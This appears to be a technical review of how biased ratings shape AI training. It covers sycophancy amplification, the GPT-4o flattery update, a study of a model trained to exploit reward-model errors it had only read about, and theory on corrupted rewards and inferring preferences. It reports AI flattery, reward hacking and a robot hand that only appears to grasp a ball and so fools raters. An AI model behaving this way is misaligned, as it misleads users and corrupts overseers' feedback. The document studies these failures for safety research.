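The table shows the effect of an offset of 0.5 when flattering and blunt answers would otherwise get the same score. One column is for a model that initially flatters in 20% of its answers, and the other is for a model that initially flatters in 1%.

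| Penalty β | Factor on the odds | Flattering share, starting from 20% | Flattering share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.98% | 99.6% |

A chatbot can thus become far more one-sided than the people who rated it. When β is 1, the factor equals the raters' odds, so a 60% preference for flattery multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5. When β is 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so a model that started with 20% flattering answers ends with 94%.

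The agent with the report always took the action with the highest expected rating, so a bias changed its choice only if it was larger than the gap between the two options. With a penalty, the change is gradual and every bias has some effect. Suppose the blunt answer is better by 1 point, but flattery adds 0.41 points to the other answer's score. The blunt answer still scores higher, so an agent that always took the best-rated answer would never flatter. If β = 0.5 and the chatbot initially flatters 20% of the time, training on unbiased scores would reduce that to 3.3%. Training on the biased scores also reduces flattery, but only to 7.1%, about twice as much as without the bias.

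A penalised policy also never reaches strict dominance, because each kind of answer keeps some probability. The offset has less effect on prompts where flattery would be a serious mistake. But as β approaches zero, the policy approaches that of an agent that always picks the highest-scoring answer. At β = 0.05, the model in the table gives about one blunt answer in 5,500, which few users would notice.

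### When training amplifies agreement

Real answers of the same kind do not all score alike, so a single offset is a simplification. Shapira and colleagues worked out the general case for sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Their measure of bias is the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer y₁ to a correcting answer y₀:

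B = average of ln [P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁)]

The average covers pairs drawn from the starting model's own answers. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, B equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones.

The share of comparisons that agreement wins is not enough to determine the sign of B. For example, raters might choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09, so the correcting answers have the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen for any share of wins below 100%.

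They also show that B can predict the wrong direction when the raters' choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. In one constructed case with four answers, B is about 0.32 in favour of agreement, while the best-fitting scores favour correction by about 0.07. B still predicts the direction correctly if it is large compared with the model's errors in fitting the raters' choices.

Training makes agreement more common on a given prompt if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When the penalty is strong, this condition reduces to comparing average scores, so the sign of B determines whether agreement increases. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine correcting answers in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The agreeing answers then have twice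 the average score of the correcting ones. With β = 5, the averages of exp(r/β) are 1.22 for agreeing answers and 1.17 for correcting ones, so training increases agreement. With β = 1, they are 2.7 and 15.7, and training reduces agreement because the policy moves towards the rare corrections that score 5. Similarly, a few very highly rated flattering answers could make training increase agreement even if correcting answers had the higher average score.

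The change also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the user. If it agrees with probability p, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), other things being equal. The change is therefore small when the model almost always corrects the user, because training has few agreeing responses to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user also offers a wrong guess. One user, for example, asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, each trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. The proportion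 was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The 30–40% figure is also an uncertain measure of agreement itself, because the two instructions may have produced different writing styles, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth of tone.

The researchers next had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so a pattern like this was to be expected. But the test does show that a gap in scores between answers written to order predicts what happens with answers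 the chatbot writes without such instructions. In a separate comparison, the chatbot was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. Their penalty is the smallest that prevents training from increasing agreement:

λ = β · ln (m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

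where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) for agreeing and correcting answers. If the two kinds differ only by an offset b, the formula gives λ = b, and the penalty cancels the bias exactly. They prove that, of all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is the closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

The guarantee covers only increases. In the example where the bias left 7.1% flattery instead of 3.3%, training had reduced flattery from 20%, so λ would be zero and the bias would remain. The correction also needs a program that reliably detects agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the chatbot to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived their correction mathematically but did not train a model with it. They cite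 Papadatos and Freedman, who had reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

### How much raters favour agreement

In practice, the size of b depends on the raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured it in three large collections of human comparisons. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer validated what the user had said, then checked whether people had chosen the more validating answer.

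| Collection | Chosen answer more validating | Equal | Chosen answer less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers comparing chatbots) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these gaps modest. Excluding ties, people chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections, close to the 60% used above, and 52% of the time in the third. In Bradley-Terry terms, these rates correspond to offsets of about 0.36 for the first two collections and 0.1 for the third. But if the penalty is weak, an offset of 0.36 could still cause a large change in behaviour.

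Only part of that offset is an error, though, because agreeing with a user who is right is good practice, and much of the preference for validation appeared where the user's claim was valid. The clearest evidence of bias comes from invalid claims, where the datasets differ. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less validating one by 2.3. The bias seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. Even from sound preferences, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general if most users in the data are right.

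Shapira and colleagues conjecture that some of the bias comes from raters who share the user's mistake. They expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and weaker when someone else does. Comparing these three collections can't test this conjecture reliably, because they also differ in many other ways.

A rater's condition while rating might matter as well as the rater's opinions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesises that people who work for long periods under strain, often reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort over answers that soon turn to practical help. The paper provides a framework for testing this but no data. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it is not known how often the people who compare chatbot answers work under similar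 conditions.

The paper's arithmetic shows why a small effect could still matter. Suppose strain affects 20% of the ratings and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. A comparison that would have split evenly now splits 53 to 47, and the learned offset is 0.12. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a comforting answer by 3.3, which would raise its share from 20% to 45%. The same 3-point shift would produce a larger offset in a lopsided comparison, such as 0.39 for a move from 90% to 93%.

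If raters work in groups under the same conditions, their errors are also correlated. This does not change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. If raters work in groups of n with a correlation of ρ inside each group, dividing the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent raters. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate chatbots.

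The paper describes a planned pilot study that would give 200 prompts to successive versions of an open model. The study would check whether the predicted style, in which comfort comes first and lasts longer, appears mainly on prompts about distress. A positive result would show that the proposed measures of style work, but not that strained raters caused the style. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Only companies that keep records on individual raters could test this prediction.

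### Following the bias through training

None of this shows that training transmits a bias of known direction. To test that, Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced the human raters with a language model judge whose instructions they could control. They started with several thousand values that people can ask a chatbot to show and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked another language model to write the judge's marking instructions for each value. Some of these instructions openly favoured agreement. For example, those for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

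For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that emphasised the value and another copy with a judge that favoured its opposite. They then counted how often each copy agreed with a user when it should have corrected or qualified what the user said.

| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement with the value emphasised |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
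| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

After 1,000 steps, all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. The rates averaged 39.9% for the copies trained to show the values, 36.9% for the others, and 37.9% for a copy trained by a neutral judge. The largest gap, for supportiveness, was 6 points.

This is good evidence that a judge's bias passes into a model's behaviour and grows with training. The effect is smaller than those in the table for different values of β, but the table describes training that reaches its optimum, and here the gap was still widening when training stopped. The researchers had also chosen the values to produce an effect, and with 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect without training. When they placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate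 agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

Parts of training other than ratings can also make a chatbot sycophantic. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally train it on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage. They tested whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and whether it flatters people who ask for personal advice.

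| Test | Model | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Adopts opinions | SmolLM3 | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 74.5% | 73.7% |

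Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and reduced it in another four. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's tendency to adopt opinions, came from a final training stage that used no preference ratings and instead rewarded answers a program can check.

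Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. The evidence from these models supports that conclusion, although a change in percentage points can look smaller than it is when the starting rate is high. For example, Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% roughly doubles the odds of adopting the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues' analysis also gives reason to expect a mixture of increases and decreases, since they found that reward models favoured agreement on some prompts and correction on a larger number.

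The result is weaker evidence about human raters. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger chatbots that had already gone through preference training, so bias from that earlier training may have entered through the examples. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the developers of those chatbots do not publish their methods. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o supplied ratings for Tülu 3's preference training as well as some of its example answers, so for Tülu 3 the study partly measured the effect of another model's preferences. Yang and colleagues did find that, for all three models, the answers chosen in the preference data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity.

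### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of rater bias in a product also involved GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

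OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

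Reweighting can have this effect even if no signal becomes more biased. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.3 lower than blunt ones, and users' thumbs ratings score them 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, flattering answers score 0.14 lower on the combined reward. If the two signals have equal weight, they score 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1 and flattering answers starting at 20% of all answers, training reduces their share to about 6% under the first weighting and raises it to about 40% under the second.

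OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes, including user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data, may together have contributed to the sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial on its own. The case is consistent with the formulas above and supports the claim that user feedback can carry a bias towards agreement. But OpenAI published no measurements that separate the effects of the changes, so the case cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from that bias.

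OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' positive response. It has since called this the wrong decision.

### Biases that training never rewarded

In all these cases, the model learned a bias because acting on it raised the model's rewards. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) examined whether a model could also learn to exploit biases that had never earned it a reward. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as a supposed tendency to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate. After they trained the model to exploit some of these errors, it also exploited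 others that it had encountered only in the documents.

The formula for the penalised policy does not predict this, because it treats every prompt separately. Under the formula, an offset on recipes with chocolate would make chocolate more common in recipes and change nothing else. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on many separate biases can teach it what they have in common. In this case, the model came to give whatever kind of answer it had learned that reward models score highly.

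The researchers deliberately built this model and supplied the descriptions themselves, so the experiment shows that such a spread is possible, but not how often ordinary training causes it. Still, a developer who removes every bias found in the training rewards may have a model that exploits other biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained each model with a single judge and tested it only for sycophancy, so their experiment doesn't show whether a judge with an unintended bias causes a milder form of the same spread.

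## Why ratings alone cannot reveal the bias

A developer who knew the bias could subtract it from the ratings before training, but the ratings alone cannot reveal it, because a biased overseer and an unbiased one with different priorities can give the same ratings. Suppose an overseer rates sending a report at 17 if it is sound and 7 if it is flawed, and holding it at 4 if it is sound and 6 if it is flawed. The overseer may be overrating sending by 7 points, in which case the agent should hold doubtful reports. Or the overseer may have no bias and care a great deal about prompt delivery, in which case the agent should send every report.

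The same problem affects any set of ratings. Since R = V + b, adding an arbitrary amount f(a,s) to the true value and taking it off the bias gives another split that fits just as well:

R(a,s) = [V(a,s) + f(a,s)] + [b(a,s) − f(a,s)]

The four ratings give four equations with eight unknowns. More ratings would give a more precise estimate of the 17 for sending a sound report, but would not show how much of the 17 is bias. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data would not determine it. The ambiguity extends to harmful biases, because f can favour one action over another.

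Patterns in the ratings, such as a preference for longer answers, can suggest where to look for a bias but do not prove that one exists. When raters applying the same standard disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

### The corrupted-reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this ambiguity a formal model. A state in their model is the agent's whole situation, such as standing in the shower. The agent always knows which state it is in, but not whether it can trust the reward there. The model consists of:

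- a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another
- a true reward V(s) between 0 and 1 for each state
- a corruption function C, which turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes, so that R(s) = C(s, V(s))

A state is corrupt if the observed reward there can differ from the true one. The cause may be a software bug, a faulty sensor, a mistaken supervisor or an agent that has tampered with its own reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward.

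Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that environment would. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have in any environment that it has not ruled out. They prove that, if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

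1. Take an environment with true rewards V and corruption function C. In its mirror image, the true rewards are 1 − V, and the corruption function turns each of them back into V before applying C.
2. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image.
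4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original. The highest possible total in the mirror image is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image.
5. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. M − m is also the most regret that any policy could have in the original. Applying the argument to the environment where M − m is largest gives the result.

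Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes, and observes a reward of 1 for the shower and 0.6 for the cakes.

| | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bake cakes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The robot loses 0.6 per step if it stands in the shower in world A or bakes cakes in world B. Choosing at random loses an average of 0.3 per step in either world, and no other strategy can guarantee a smaller loss. Assuming that large errors are rare would make matters worse by favouring world B, which requires an error of only 0.2 on the cakes, while world A requires an error of 1 on the shower. People favour world A because they know that water damages electronics, which the robot cannot learn from its rewards.

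Everitt and colleagues do not find this result surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed and true rewards. They therefore made the problem easier by assuming that at most a fixed number of states are corrupt, that many states have high true rewards, and that the agent can go to any state and stay there. They then constructed a case with at most two corrupt states in which an ordinary reward-maximising agent still does almost as badly as possible. With ten states, it loses 0.9 per step out of a maximum reward of 1.

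An agent that treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly. After visiting every state, it settles on the one it thinks best. But even if it is confident in that choice, the same observations could come from an environment where that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward.

### Feedback from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward for a state only by being in it. The robot receives the shower's excellent rating only while it stands in the shower, so nothing contradicts the faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

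The smallest example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state gives corrupt feedback.

| Feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state reports only its own reward | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each state reports both rewards | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |

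In the second row, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward when it can ask about that state from either a state known to be safe or more than 2q states. For example, if at most two states are corrupt, five observing states are enough, because at least three of them will give the true reward, and three is a majority.

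The method requires a limit on the number of corrupt states, and if there is no safe state, the agent must also know that limit. It also assumes that errors depend on the state from which the agent asks for a rating, which is plausible for a faulty sensor but not for a biased rater. Someone who overrates long answers will do so in every state, so five ratings from different states are no better than one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is consistently corrupt. They suggest different assumptions for mistaken human evaluations.

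### Choosing at random among well-rated options

Everitt and colleagues' second remedy, quantilisation, comes from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor and needs no feedback beyond the ordinary rewards. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. This helps because an agent that looks for the highest reward will find an inflated one even if they are rare, while an agent that picks at random from a long list will probably avoid them.

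Let ρ be the largest possible fraction of corrupt states. The assumption about high rewards means that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states are on the list, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most ρ/(1 − δ). A corrupt state may be worth nothing, but any other state on the list is worth at least δ. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

δ · [1 − ρ/(1 − δ)]

The guaranteed true reward per step is highest when the threshold δ is 1 − √ρ, where it equals (1 − √ρ)². If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this threshold is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step. If up to a quarter of states are corrupt, the guarantee falls to 0.25. Everitt and colleagues also developed a version for agents that cannot stay in one state, but its guarantee is often much weaker, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

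The test of the simple version used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. Empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table compares the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that seeks the highest total reward. The last column gives the average for choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

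| Goal tiles | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising did much better when there were several goal tiles, but the stricter version failed when there was only one. The guarantee does not apply to this grid, because most tiles have low rewards. The averages hide large differences between runs, since an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there.

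Quantilisation protects against rare errors, however large they are. But a preference for long answers usually causes modest errors in a large share of the ratings. For such errors, the earlier limit is more useful: a single choice loses at most 2e, where e is the largest error in either direction. Everitt and colleagues considered limiting the size of errors but rejected this approach because a corrupt state in their examples can have a very high observed reward and a true reward of zero.

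### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Developers could instead try to learn what people value by watching what they do, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, proved that this runs into the same ambiguity. They describe a person by preferences V and a planner p, which turns preferences into behaviour π:

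p(V) = π

The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, the person could still have any preferences, because for any preferences V there is a planner that ignores V and always produces the same behaviour π. Giving a rating is also behaviour, so the result applies to biased raters too.

Somebody who keeps losing at chess, for example, may want to win but play badly, or want to lose and play well. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that acting on the wrong preferences can lead to very high regret. The best policy for V is the worst for −V, so an agent that cannot tell them apart has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum, as in the corrupted-reward model.

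Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. Every explanation must reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program that does only that. Three bad explanations are barely longer:

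- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action by that standard.

A sensible explanation takes more code because it must also specify where the person makes mistakes and how serious they are. Even if a search found it, we could not use simplicity to choose it over its opposite, because reversing both the preferences and the planner adds little more than a minus sign to the code.

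For ratings, the corresponding simple explanations are that the rater is always right (b = 0) and that the ratings reveal nothing about value (V = 0). A developer who prefers simplicity might therefore conclude that the ratings are unbiased.

The simplicity argument is less conclusive than the theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is short. The formal version also assumes that no short program can infer the person's mistakes from their behaviour alone.

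People nevertheless infer each other's preferences all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people do this by relying on "normative assumptions", which behaviour alone cannot establish. For example, a contestant in a spelling competition might get a letter wrong, swear and blush. An observer who assumes that embarrassment is a sign of failure can conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. Given such an assumption, simplicity becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that embarrassment means much the same thing each time.

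### Learning a person's biases

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to work around the theorem. It gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. An observer who assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys working through the night. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning, including its biases, and to infer the rewards the person was pursuing.

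Some researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough to reveal the bias, because somebody who consistently pursues a goal behaves just like somebody who consistently fails to avoid it. The researchers therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that they already knew what the person wants in some of the tasks.

The tests used simulated people navigating small grids. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward. The table shows the share of available reward an agent obtained by acting on the inferred preferences, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person.

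| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the person is optimal apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, with known rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the biases, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The version in the last row nevertheless predicted behaviour better. For an optimal person on grids with rearranged walls, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a near-optimal planner. A developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

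The neural network used to learn the biases also planned less accurately than an exact calculation. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, at least with the neural planners of the time.

### When the model of the rater is partly wrong

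Any practical model of a rater will contain errors. In the simplest case, a developer estimates the bias as b̂ and subtracts it from the ratings:

R − b̂ = V + (b − b̂)

After the correction, the estimation error b − b̂ remains as a bias. If the true offset on sending is 7 points and the developer subtracts 5, the remaining 2 points lower the agent's threshold for sending the report from one half to one third. If the developer subtracts 9, the offset becomes −2 and the threshold rises to two thirds. The correction reduces the bias as long as the estimate has the right sign and is less than twice the true offset.

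When a developer infers a person's preferences from behaviour, a small error in the model of how that person acts can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) describe preferences by parameters θ and choose the values that make the observed behaviour most probable. They measure the error in the model by the KL divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one. For tasks with continuous actions, they prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the squared error in θ exceeds half its largest possible value.

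In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers give more reward if θ is near 1, and low numbers do if θ is near 0. If the person picks 0.9, the assumed model infers that θ is near 1. But if the real person's θ is below 0.001, they are about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. This interval can be so narrow that the model is almost exactly right on average, yet the best estimate of θ after a pick of 0.9 is near 0.

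Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, since the quirk has to occur exactly where the data happen to lie. Under a further condition, they prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies)

The average covers the situations the person encounters. The condition is strong log-concavity, and the constant c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, once a change in θ has made an action less attractive, a further change in the same direction cannot make it attractive again. For instance, making chocolate more rewarding should never make somebody switch back to vanilla. Under this condition, halving the error in the model halves the upper bound on the error in θ. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks.

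They also tested the relationship on a game in which players land a spacecraft, using recordings from ten people. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers adjusted their model of the players from near-perfect play towards how people actually played, they inferred the pad's location with steadily less error.

This result is encouraging for developers who already have a roughly correct model, but it does not help others find one. The proof assumes that the data would identify θ uniquely if the model were correct, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. In the landing game, only the position of the pad had to be inferred, and the researchers could measure the players' mistakes because they already knew that position.

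### Modelling what the overseer believes

Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) focuses on errors caused by false beliefs about what an agent has done. It describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and people rated it highly. A developer who knew what the viewers believed could treat the high rating as approval of grasping.

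In their model, the overseer cares about certain features of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it grasps the ball. Let v(i) be the value of feature i, λ(i) the extent to which the feature is really present, and ε(i) the extent to which the overseer believes it is. Then

V = Σ λ(i) · v(i) and R = Σ ε(i) · v(i)

and the bias is Σ [ε(i) − λ(i)] · v(i). If hovering gets a rating of 10 because the overseer is certain that the hand has grasped the ball, then grasping is worth 10, and the hovering itself is worth nothing.

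Ratings do not always determine how much the overseer values each feature. If the overseer assumes that every ball the hand grasps is also undamaged, a rating of 10 shows that the two features are worth 10 together, but not how bad it would be to grasp the ball and crush it. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the overseer's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

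The outside information here is the model of the overseer's beliefs. Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows everything about how the overseer forms ratings except the values v(i). They relax this assumption by showing that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they did not test this.

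This approach also cannot correct biases that do not come from false beliefs. If an overseer recognises flattery and rewards it anyway, the model counts flattery as something the overseer values, even if the overseer would reject it on reflection.

### Learning whom to trust

An agent with several overseers could try to work out which are reliable. The usual methods rely on agreement, taking the median rating or giving more weight to raters who tend to agree with the others. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) considers the case where most raters share a bias. If the average rating favours the wrong action by a fixed margin, an agent that learns to maximise the average will eventually choose that action almost every time, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps.

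Their solution is to check the raters occasionally against "axioms", which are facts or safety rules that do not depend on anybody's opinion. Every rater starts with the same weight. On a random 10% of steps, the agent obtains a reference score z from an axiom, compares it with each rater's score y, and multiplies that rater's weight by

exp(−η · |y − z|)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and learns from the weighted average of the ratings. The number η controls how quickly the weights change, and it was 0.5 in two of the three tests below. At that value, a rater whose score is 1 point further from the reference than another's loses about 39% of their weight relative to the other at each check. If eight raters in ten are biased by 1 point and the others are accurate, the biased group's share of the total weight falls from 80% to about 3% after ten checks.

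Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method in three simulated settings, with 80% of the raters biased in each.

| Setting | The shared bias | Outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a goal worth 20 and lava worth −50 | Raters give 10 to a worthless "candy" square and only −1 to lava | A safety rule that scores lava at −50 |
| One-legged robot that should hop forward | Raters penalise any movement | The true reward, according to the list of settings |
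| Repeated choice among ten options | Raters favour the wrong options | A noisy signal of the true reward |

In the first setting, agents trained on the average or median rating went for the candy, while an agent trained with the new method learned to avoid it. In the second, an agent trained on the average rating learned to stand still, while one trained with the new method hopped about as well as one trained on the true reward. In the third, methods based on agreement worked well when 20% of raters were biased but failed at 60%. When all raters were biased, every method failed because no rater was reliable. Ghasemi and Crowley write that every rater's weight then falls to zero, but their algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1, so at least one rater always has a weight above zero.

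The agent succeeds on the grid only because the raters who overrate candy also understate the danger of lava. The safety rule covers only lava, so checking raters on lava exposes the biased ones. If they had been honest about lava and wrong only about candy, every rater would have passed the check and the agent would still have gone for the candy. The proof requires that biased raters do worse than accurate ones on the checks.

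The second setting is weaker evidence, because an agent with access to the true reward hardly needs raters. Elsewhere, the paper describes the check as a simpler test of whether the robot moves forward when it makes an effort, which would be more realistic.

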